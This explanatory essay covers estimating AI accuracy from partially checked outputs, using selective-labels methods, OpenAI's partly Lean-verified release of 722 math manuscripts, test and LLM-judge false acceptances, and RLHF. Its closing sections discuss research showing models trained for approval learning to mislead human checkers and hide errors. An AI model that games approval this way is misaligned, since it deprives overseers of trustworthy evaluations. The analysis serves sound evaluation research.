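An analyst can hide the overlap problem without solving it by merging classes. Suppose the company combines the medium and hard answers into a single "difficult" class of 400, of which it has checked 100. Every class now has some checked answers. Reweighting gives 90% of 400, or 360 right answers, and an overall accuracy of 94.8%. That figure depends entirely on assuming that hard answers are as accurate as medium ones, and the merged spreadsheet no longer shows this assumption. If the company had never recorded difficulty, overlap would seem to hold for the whole set, and reweighting would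 give the original 96.7%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes a real group without overlap. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model that predicts how released defendants behave will have no outcomes for those who are ineligible. It can still produce predictions for them, but only by extrapolating from other defendants, and those predictions may be wrong. People extrapolate in the same way when they use an AI system's record on checked answers to judge the hard answers that nobody could check.

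### Selective labels and the most lenient judge

Bail is the standard example of the selective labels problem, in which people see an outcome only for the cases that a human decision let through. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him beforehand. Researchers who score a prediction model only on released defendants therefore measure how well it predicts the behaviour of that group. Released defendants may differ from jailed ones even if their files look the same, because the judge may have known something that the files omit, such as gang membership.

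The gap is one-sided, as D'Amour (2025) shows in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* with the example of a microlending company he consulted for. When the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment data showed whether the model was right, but there was no such data when the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused. The company could therefore measure the effect of stricter lending, but not of lending to people its officers had turned away.

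Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who coined the term "selective labels" in a 2017 paper, proposed a partial solution called contraction. It requires that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix, and that some judges release more people than others. With invented numbers, the method works as follows:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose she handled 1,000 defendants and released 900.
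2. Choose a release rate at which to test the model, such as 70%. At that rate the model has to jail 300 of the 1,000.
3. The judge has already jailed 100. Rank the 900 she released by the model's risk score, and remove the 200 with the highest scores, as if the model had jailed them.
4. Count the failures to appear among the remaining 700. The judge released all of them, so the court knows what each one did. Suppose 56 failed to appear.
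5. Divide by all 1,000 defendants, which gives a failure rate of 5.6%. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 70% of a similar group. If 80 of every 1,000 defendants she saw went free and failed to appear, her rate is 8%, and the model seems to do better.

The method can test the model only up to the most lenient judge's release rate. To test it at 95%, researchers would need to know what 50 of the people she jailed would have done if released, and no court has that information. Similarly, a track record covers only the answers that the most capable checker can judge. If the best engineer available can reach a verdict on 90% of a system's answers, the record doesn't show how many of the remaining 10% are correct, even if less capable colleagues also check answers.

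The third step of contraction also assumes that the model would jail everyone the judge jailed, although it might have released some of them. Suppose the model's list of the 300 riskiest defendants includes only 60 of the 100 whom the judge jailed. The model alone would release the other 40, together with 660 of the people she released. If 50 of those 660 failed to appear, the model's true failure rate lies between 5%, if all 40 would have appeared, and 9%, if none would have. Contraction gives 5.6%, and the stricter judge's 8% falls inside the range, so the model may be no better than she is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) makes the same criticism in general terms, describing the 2017 method as returning one point from the set of values that fit the data.

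### Comparing several reviewers

Differences between reviewers can be informative in the same way as differences between judges, provided that the company assigns answers at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) treats the assignment as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether an outcome is observed but is unrelated to the truth about the case.

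Suppose the company gives two engineers similar random batches, each with 300 medium answers. The first reaches a verdict on 100 and finds 90 right (90%). The second reaches a verdict on 200 and finds 160 right (80%). If verdicts were missing at random within the medium class, the two rates should be about equal. The gap is therefore evidence against that assumption, which the first engineer's records alone could not provide.

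In a simple case like this, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive divides the extra right answers by the extra verdicts, so the rate is (160 − 90) ÷ (200 − 100), or 70%. Applying that rate to the whole medium class gives 210 right answers out of 300. This estimate is correct only if the answers that the second engineer can check but the first cannot are right as often as the class as a whole. They might well be harder than the answers both can check and easier than those neither can. Chen and colleagues consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong in general, and they derive bounds for when those conditions fail.

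The second engineer's verdicts on the medium class show that at least 160 of 300 answers are right and at least 40 are wrong, so accuracy is between 53% and 87%. A third engineer with a similar batch, who is especially good at finding mistakes, might reach only 120 verdicts but find 70 wrong answers. That lowers the upper bound to 230 of 300, or 77%. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues apply this reasoning to human decision-makers, taking the number of successes from one group and the number of failures from another to get a narrower range than the most lenient group alone would give. Several reviewers together can therefore narrow the bounds more than the single reviewer with the most verdicts. None of the three engineers has any verdicts on the hard answers, so the bounds there stay at 0 and 100%.

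The method is weaker for reviewers than for judges because reviewers also decide whether an answer is correct. The court sees whether a released defendant comes back, whichever judge released him. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they say that the observed outcome depends only on the decision to release and the truth. But two engineers may disagree about the same answer, and the one who reaches more verdicts may do so by being less careful. The difference between their rates then reflects their standards as well as the quality of the answers.

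### Learning something without overlap

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study which combinations of accuracy and fairness between two groups are achievable by any algorithm that guides decisions such as lending and bail. If outcomes are missing at random and every kind of case has at least some fixed minimum chance of being observed, the data determine the answer exactly. The minimum guards against the instability that Cronin and Vickers found when researchers check very few cases of one kind. If nothing restricts how cases were selected, the data determine only a range, and the paper derives the narrowest one for a particular pair of accuracy and fairness measures. It also warns that accuracy computed from observed outcomes alone may be overstated where it matters most. A regulator could then be wrong about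 whether a system meets the EU AI Act's requirement of appropriate accuracy.

Between the two extremes, Rambachan and colleagues let unchecked cases differ from similar checked ones by a limited amount, and examine how the conclusions change as the limit grows. They applied this to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between applicants, a credit score seemed more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated the "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded difference at which this disparity would vanish. Readers can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

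The company can use the same method. Suppose it needs at least 80% of all 1,000 answers to be right, and pessimistically counts every hard answer as wrong. If the unchecked easy and medium answers are as accurate as the checked ones, 858 answers are right. Each percentage point by which those 300 unchecked answers are less accurate removes three right answers, so the company meets its requirement unless they are more than 19 points worse than the checked answers in their class. Its engineers might reasonably doubt that the gap is that large. If the company needed 90%, the system would have to get 42 of the 100 hard answers right even with no gap, and the company couldn't show that by analysing the easy and medium ones. The method needs overlap too, because it starts from the accuracy of checked answers of the same kind.

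We can sometimes tell which of two systems is better without knowing either one's full error rate. D'Amour describes a result of this kind by Ben-Michael and colleagues for randomised trials. In an illustrative lending trial, one group of officers works without AI advice and approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 540 repay. A second group has AI advice and approves 650 of 1,000 similar applicants, of whom 595 repay. Let G be the number of applicants per 1,000 who would repay if they got a loan. The first group wrongly refused G − 540 people and the second G − 595. G is unknown, but it cancels when we subtract, so the officers with advice wrongly refused 55 fewer people. They also made 55 bad loans instead of 60, so they did better on both counts. Liu and colleagues reach a related conclusion without a trial. In some cases they can construct an alternative to an existing algorithm that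 is more accurate for both of the groups being compared for fairness, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

This works because whether an applicant would repay doesn't depend on which group of officers reviews the application. Two AI systems that write proofs or recommendations each produce their own output, and one can be wrong where the other is right. They have no shared unknown like G that cancels out, so comparing them on hard outputs requires checking those outputs.

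### Using expert opinion in place of the missing verdicts

When no one can check an outcome, researchers can still rely on experts' judgement of what it would have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed this for cases that people nearly always decide the same way. They studied 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The researchers could see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only for investigated reports. Where a model of the workers' decisions estimated less than a 5% chance of investigation, they treated the workers' judgement as the truth and recorded that no placement was needed.

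On the real data this made little difference to the measured accuracy, probably because few reports were so clear-cut. The researchers also altered the data so that workers correctly screened out a large share of reports. A model trained only on investigated reports then performed very poorly on part of the range, but this was visible only when the test included the reports that workers had screened out.

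The method depends on experts agreeing and being right when they do. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception, and they leave that case to later work. Experts may also disagree about an AI system's hard outputs, as they may about the laboratory's choice between two research programmes.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with predictions of neurological recovery. A doctor who expects no recovery may withdraw life support, and then nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. According to the paper, weighting is hard to justify here, because whether an outcome is seen depends on the same judgement the model is meant to support, and perhaps on things that only people at the bedside noticed. The paper therefore uses ordinary accuracy measures for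 patients whose outcome is certain, and separately compares the model with experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others. The company could report its results the same way, giving 95.3% as its estimate for the 900 easy and medium answers and listing the engineers' opinions of the 100 hard ones separately.

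## What happened when hundreds of AI proofs were published and only some had been checked?

The company in the invented example could not tell how many of its unchecked answers were wrong. OpenAI was in a similar position on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased AI model had written. It sorted them into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. For some of the main results it also published a formalisation, a version of the proof written in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a formalisation might contain errors.

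The manuscripts came from a test of the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks no longer left room to measure improvement. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

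Reports differ on how much of the release had passed a Lean check, but they imply that between half and two thirds of the results had no full check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 127 of the 372 problems as checked, or 34%. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42% of the main results. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The figures may count different things, since a problem family can contain several results, and OpenAI said it would keep adding formalisations.

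The formalised results were spread unevenly. *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification. That is a smaller share than in the whole release, whether he meant one of the thirty or one of the seven.

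*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 families that deal with prominent problems and labelled 19 as having a Lean version of the headline result, two after only a partial inspection. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and a result on how fast computers can multiply matrices both had Lean versions, but a case of the Hodge conjecture and a proof about Kakeya sets in four dimensions did not. Fame therefore doesn't explain which results OpenAI formalised. One likely reason is that some fields use objects that Lean's library doesn't yet define.

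### What a Lean check establishes

To formalise a result, a person or a model writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using Lean definitions of every object in it, and then writes the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel is a far more dependable reference standard than a tired person reading a 150-page manuscript, but it only checks whether the formal statement has been proved. Somebody still has to judge whether that statement is the intended theorem.

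Small conventions can make a statement in Lean differ from the ordinary mathematical statement it resembles. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. One can therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative for natural numbers, which is false for ordinary subtraction.

Such mistakes are common even when experts write the statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that its compilers formalised 50 theorem statements by hand and reviewed them, then used AI models to look for errors and found mistakes in 11 of them. In 7 other cases the original paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a repository of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by 2 October. These rates may not apply to OpenAI's files, because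 writing a proof exposes some of the mistakes, since nobody can prove a false statement. But a model can easily prove a statement that is accidentally too weak, and Lean will accept the proof.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published both a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two do not correspond. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes one mismatch, a lemma in which OpenAI's paper claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the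 theorem is probably true, but mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's lemma cannot rely on the Lean check.

Lean code in a family may not cover the family's main claim. Xie found five families in which it covered only a companion result.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or worth having. Xie lists rediscovery without citation among the recurring patterns in the prominent families. A proof that passes the check can also be hard to learn from. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compiled 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and compared them with mathlib, Lean's main library. Removing the intermediate claims shortened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's, which means many of the claims in OpenAI's proofs were unnecessary.

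### Corrections since the release

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying hypotheses. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

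The three withdrawn papers belonged to a cluster without Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The press reports do not break down the 14 revised papers this way. Some may well have had Lean code, because a formalised paper can still need a clearer hypothesis or a corrected sentence.

The withdrawals also show that errors in such a collection are not independent. One mistake led to the withdrawal of three papers, and Xie's survey lists more families that depend on other OpenAI manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that the cascade did not surprise him and that he expected people to find more errors.

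People have since found errors, though the number is hard to track. OpenAI promised to record corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public, so anybody could compile a tally from the repository. Infobae's 29 November article still reports three withdrawals and 42% formalised, but its withdrawal figure comes from October reports. Citing The Conversation, it adds that OpenAI had corrected other papers whose errors invalidated their conclusions.

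*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a more systematic search for mistakes. The developers of OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, ran it on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems, including one on four-dimensional Kakeya sets. At least one of the problems, on unit distances in the plane, goes back to an OpenAI result from May, so the set is not a sample of the October release. In every preprint, the tool found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but all the main conclusions survived revision. The developers have an interest in showing that their tool works, but the expert confirmation makes the finding more credible.

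Each of the eleven preprints had at least one step that did not hold as published, but all eleven main conclusions held after repair. Mathematicians usually care more about the conclusion, and human papers contain repairable mistakes too. But someone who builds on a single lemma needs that lemma to be correct.

Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be good, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more by now if it were not. That is a fair point about the famous results, which attract readers, but it is weaker for the rest, because people find errors only in papers they read closely. Many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest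 results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. We would see few reported errors if nearly all the proofs were sound, but also if hardly anyone had read them through.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or correctable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have not been checked in Lean.

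### How many of the results could be right

A result counts as right here if its main conclusion holds, and we assume that every formalised result is right. The worst-case bounds on the overall share of right results, which assume nothing about the unchecked ones, are then the formalised share and 100%. The table gives the overall share for several guesses about how many of the unformalised results are right, using both the 42% and the 34% count.

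| Share of unformalised results that are right | Overall, if 42% are formalised | Overall, if 34% are formalised |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% |
| 70% | 83% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% | 67% |
| 0% | 42% | 34% |

The bottom row is far too pessimistic, given expert opinion so far, and the withdrawals rule out the top row for the collection as OpenAI first posted it. But the withdrawals barely change the upper bound. The three withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the 722, and counting all 14 revised manuscripts as wrong too would raise the known errors to only 2.4%. Where the true figure falls between the extremes depends on results that few people have examined.

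In the earlier example, the company's engineers could find wrong answers among the ones they checked, but a record of Lean checks contains no wrong answers. If a model gets stuck trying to formalise a flawed proof, Lean doesn't report that the theorem is false, and the result stays among the unformalised ones. The formalised results are therefore 100% accurate by construction, however good the model is. Reweighting them to represent the whole release would also give 100%, but the sign error, found within a day, showed that this figure was wrong.

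The same reasoning suggests that unformalised results are wrong more often. If OpenAI tried to formalise more proofs than it managed to, the flawed ones would be among those left unformalised. The size of this effect depends on why those results have no Lean code. For many, the reason may only be that Lean lacks the definitions their fields need, in which case they could be as reliable as the formalised ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Formalising a hard result can be quick, but OpenAI put unusual resources into that one.

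The assumption that every formalised result is right is also slightly generous. If a tenth of the formal statements were not the intended theorems, and those results were wrong, the bounds would be 38% and 96% instead of 42% and 100%. Readers can reduce this doubt with fairly little work by comparing the formal statement with the intended one, without reading the proof.

### The problems the model did not solve

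The 372 families are about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed, and the 127 with Lean code are about 3%. These are not quite success rates, because the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results the company judged significant enough to publish. OpenAI said how many problems the model attempted but not which ones it failed to solve. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, and Infobae reports that by the company's own account there are thousands.

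A list of unsolved problems would show which fields the model is weak in. More usefully, it would show whether the model reports that it has no proof when it fails or writes a convincing false one, which affects how far we can trust the published results. Suppose the model finds 350 correct proofs, and OpenAI's reviewers accept all of them and a tenth of the false ones. If the model also wrote 50 false proofs, the company would publish 355 results, of which 5 (1.4%) are wrong. If it wrote 2,650 false proofs, then with equally careful review the company would publish 615 results, of which 265 (43%) are wrong.

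The wording of the task gives a concrete reason for this worry. Engadget reports that OpenAI did not release its prompts, but thezvi quotes a line that told the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if it was "open". An instruction like that discourages the model from admitting failure. However, thezvi also points out that the published reasoning shows the model spending much of its effort on verification. OpenAI published reasoning for only ten families, and nobody outside the company knows whether they are typical.

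The denominator is uncertain. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. They suggested that the model poses problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, some results may not belong to the original 4,000, and a model that is allowed to change the question has an easier task than one that is not.

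### Why OpenAI published before checking

OpenAI had already announced in September that its model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them or publishing the results. International Business Times reports that mathematicians complained that they could not verify the claims. The Navier–Stokes announcement had also prompted 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, to publish an open letter against the way AI companies were using open problems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the model kept producing proofs during the dispute, and the company had to decide what to do with them.

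It helped to set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of nine mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. On 29 September the group recommended publishing promptly, disclosing the model, prompts and computing power, and not turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Mediafax adds that the group wanted companies to formalise proofs where possible, and wanted mathematicians to be able to understand and verify results before research relied on them. The group stressed that its involvement in the October release did not validate the results.

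OpenAI says it drew on this advice. It published the manuscripts in a repository with rules for revisions and citations, and described them as raw research data rather than polished articles. It said it wanted to advance knowledge and enable further progress, and it promised to fund workshops and conferences and to withdraw papers it could not fix. But it withheld the name of the model, the prompts and the computing time for each problem, all of which the group had asked for.

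Two of the group's requests conflict, because a company that formalises everything first cannot publish promptly. Townsend thought that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have spared referees some work, and few people would have built on a faulty result. It would also have produced a record that looked perfect but gave no information about the other results. By publishing both kinds, OpenAI let outsiders see roughly how much it had not checked and gave them the chance to find the errors. The Association for Human Mathematics objected to who bears the burden, called the release a demonstration of power, and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

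Three weeks later OpenAI withheld a proof instead of publishing it. On 26 October it said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the forces between particles. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof, and has said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects readers from an unchecked proof, but until the committee releases it, outsiders have only OpenAI's claim.

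### Two earlier releases

For the First Proof challenge, eleven mathematicians set a fixed list of ten research problems on 5 February 2026 and gave everyone about a week to solve them, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The mathematicians already had solutions to check the entries against, which is rarely possible with the open problems of October.

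OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published all ten attempts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (20 February 2026), the company wrote that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct. It had at first thought a sixth, the attempt at problem 2, was also likely correct, but changed its mind within a week, following the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. Several of the other four attempts were still under review. If the five are correct, the model solved between 50% and 90% of the problems.

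The figure is for a model that had human help. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after expert feedback, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. The company admitted that the process was less clean than a proper evaluation should be. But readers could see the failures as well as the successes, and could find out that OpenAI's confidence had been misplaced in one of six cases.

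The August release had much stronger checks but a less informative record. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model, all with Lean certificates. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI estimated that the tokens used to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. It called the ten results "a selection" but did not say how many problems it had selected them from. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent similar sums on without finding a solution.

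Experts who read the nearly 250 pages closely complained about the citations, which Lean does not check. Two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, according to Scientific American, although OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade.

The August record shows ten certified proofs but not how many problems the model tried. Solving ten out of ten would be extraordinary, but if the model tried several thousand, it solved fewer than one in a hundred. The October release looks messier because it includes withdrawn papers and unread manuscripts, but it at least included an approximate number of attempts.

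## How many of the recorded successes are real?

The company that checked 600 of its AI system's 1,000 answers recorded 580 as right. The bounds and weights for its record assume that the engineers made no mistakes in checking, but the engineers may have approved some wrong answers. Such false acceptances are harder to notice than unchecked outputs because the record lists them as successes.

### What a pass is worth

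Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a check passes 95% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 900 are right and 855 of those pass. The other 100 are wrong and 20 of those pass. So 875 outputs pass, and about 98% of them are right. The table repeats the calculation for weaker systems with the same check.

| How often the system is right | Right outputs that pass | Wrong outputs that pass | All passes | Share of passes that are right |
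|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 20 | 875 | 98% |
| 50% | 475 | 100 | 575 | 83% |
| 20% | 190 | 160 | 350 | 54% |

If r is the share of outputs that are right, s the share of right outputs that pass and f the share of wrong outputs that pass, then

share of passes that are right = r × s ÷ [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

A pass is weaker evidence that an output is right when the system makes more mistakes, because more wrong outputs reach the check and some get through. A company that finds 98% of passes to be right on easy tasks therefore cannot assume the same on hard tasks, even if the check works equally well on both. The check probably works less well on hard tasks, where mistakes are harder to see. If it passed 40% of wrong outputs when the system was right half the time, only about 70% of passes would be right. Companies may also use a weaker check for hard outputs, such as a quick read instead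 of a test, which is similar to differential verification in medicine.

The pass rate itself can be too low or too high. In the table it is 87.5% for the system that is right 90% of the time, and 57.5% for the one that is right half the time. Anyone who knows s and f can work backwards from the pass rate p:

r = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the second system this gives (0.575 − 0.2) ÷ 0.75, or 50%.

Suppose the company's engineers approve every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. They approved 490 of the 500 easy answers they checked, so 480 were right and they approved 10 of the 20 wrong ones. They approved 90 of the 100 medium answers, so 80 were right and they again approved 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore make up 2% of the easy approvals and 11% of the medium ones. Reweighting the corrected counts gives 816 right answers among the 900 easy and medium ones, or 90.7%,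 compared with 95.3% before the correction. The worst-case bounds also fall, from between 58% and 98% to between 56% and 96%, because the original bounds allowed for any result among the unchecked answers but counted every verdict on the checked ones as correct.

The company can make this correction only if it knows how often its engineers approve wrong answers. To find out, someone has to recheck some of the same answers against a better reference standard.

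### Code that passes its tests

Automatic checks rarely cover everything people want from an output. A Lean check can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, and software tests cover only the behaviour their author thought to test.

Masood and Nofal (2026), in *Can You Check That?*, measured how many wrong outputs got through several automatic checks on network-management tasks. In one task, small language models turned lines from a computer's log into general templates, with wildcards in place of details such as addresses. The check tested whether the template could reproduce the original line. A correct template always can, but so can one with too many wildcards. Of the templates that passed, 14.4% were wrong for one type of log, 27.7% for another and 30.0% for a third. The best single model was right on 86%, 74% and 65% of the lines respectively, so passes were less reliable where the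 models were weaker, as the arithmetic predicts. But the log formats also differ, and the check may be laxer on some of them. A check for contradictions between network rules let through no wrong answers.

Masood and Nofal call these percentages false-accept rates, but they are shares of the accepted outputs. In the example above, f is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts. It stays at 20% while the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 2% to 17% to 46%. Readers who compare two published rates need to know which measure each one is.

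METR has twice compared software tests with people's judgement of the same code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the first comparison, which used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the attempts and found none that a project could have adopted without further work.

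Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests, too few to show much about how often passing code is bad. One of the four did not do what the task asked. The other three did, but they were not ready to use because of shortcomings such as missing documentation or too few tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, but called such estimates very rough.

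In a second, larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects. Five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores fixes for real software problems with automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

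METR used that 68% to adjust for the reviewers' inconsistency. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, METR counted this as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' score was 24 points lower than the test score.

Dividing by 68% is the correction formula with f set to zero, so it assumes maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted a tenth of the bad ones, a 34% acceptance rate would correspond to 41% rather than 50%, which would make the tests look even worse.

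But maintainers also rejected changes because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions, and for some of the newer models this was a common reason. The share of passing code that doesn't work is therefore smaller than half. METR adds that the models had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. It also found weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions was widening by about 9.6 points a year. When METR looked only at models that had been the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year and was not statistically significant.

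Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that also works. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected valid code. On this benchmark, at least, far more of the tests' errors came from accepting changes that maintainers would refuse.

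### Language models as reviewers

Many outputs, such as written advice, can't be tested by a program, and paying experts to read them all is expensive, so developers often have another language model judge them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on comments that AI models wrote to help school pupils fix 366 faulty Python programs. Human experts spent about 200 hours labelling comments from six models as valid or invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same comments.

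Most of the AI judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%), but it also rejected more valid ones than any other judge.

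If a judge passes 96% of valid outputs and 75% of invalid ones, its pass rate changes little with the quality of the work. A system that is right 90% of the time gets a pass rate of 94%, and a system that is right half the time gets 86%. Only 56% of the second system's passes are right.

Jain and colleagues found that combining judges helped a little. A majority vote of the 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and a rule that let any four judges veto a comment caught 30.9%. Estimating each judge's two error rates from comments that people had already labelled, then correcting the pass rates for them, worked much better. The corrected estimates of a model's accuracy were at most 1.2 percentage points off. This method assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model wrote the comments. That could hold for models unconnected to the judge, but it is doubtful for a model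 trained to get the judge's approval.

### Why training for approval hides errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model learns to imitate the raters and scores most of the answers. This training makes the model more accurate when raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but otherwise it rewards a wrong answer that looks right as much as a right one.

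Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and its answers go through the check from the first example. Before training, 500 answers are right and 500 are wrong. The check catches 400 of the wrong answers and misses the other 100. The table shows two possible effects of training for approval.

| | Before training | Training mostly corrects errors | Training mostly hides errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 500 | 800 | 600 |
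| Wrong answers that the check catches | 400 | 100 | 110 |
| Wrong answers that the check misses | 100 | 100 | 290 |
| Answers that pass | 575 | 860 | 860 |
| Share of passes that are right | 83% | 88% | 66% |

In the middle column the model has improved, since 300 wrong answers are now right. Training has not corrected the 100 errors that the check misses, because those answers were already getting full reward. They now make up half of the wrong answers, so f has risen from 20% to 50% even though nobody changed the check and the model is not hiding errors. An engineer who still believed that f was 20% would estimate the model's accuracy at 88%, when it is actually 80%.

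In the last column, training has turned 100 of the visible errors into right answers and 190 into errors that the check misses. The pass rate is again 86%, so the record cannot show which kind of training took place. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, 2026) expect this kind of training pressure to leave AI research with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.

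Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They trained small models with RLHF on two tasks with known answers, questions about long stories and programming problems. People then judged 250 outputs per task from the models before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points in all three set-ups (two for the stories and one for the programs), while accuracy hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in the two story set-ups, and from 30% to 48% for the programs.

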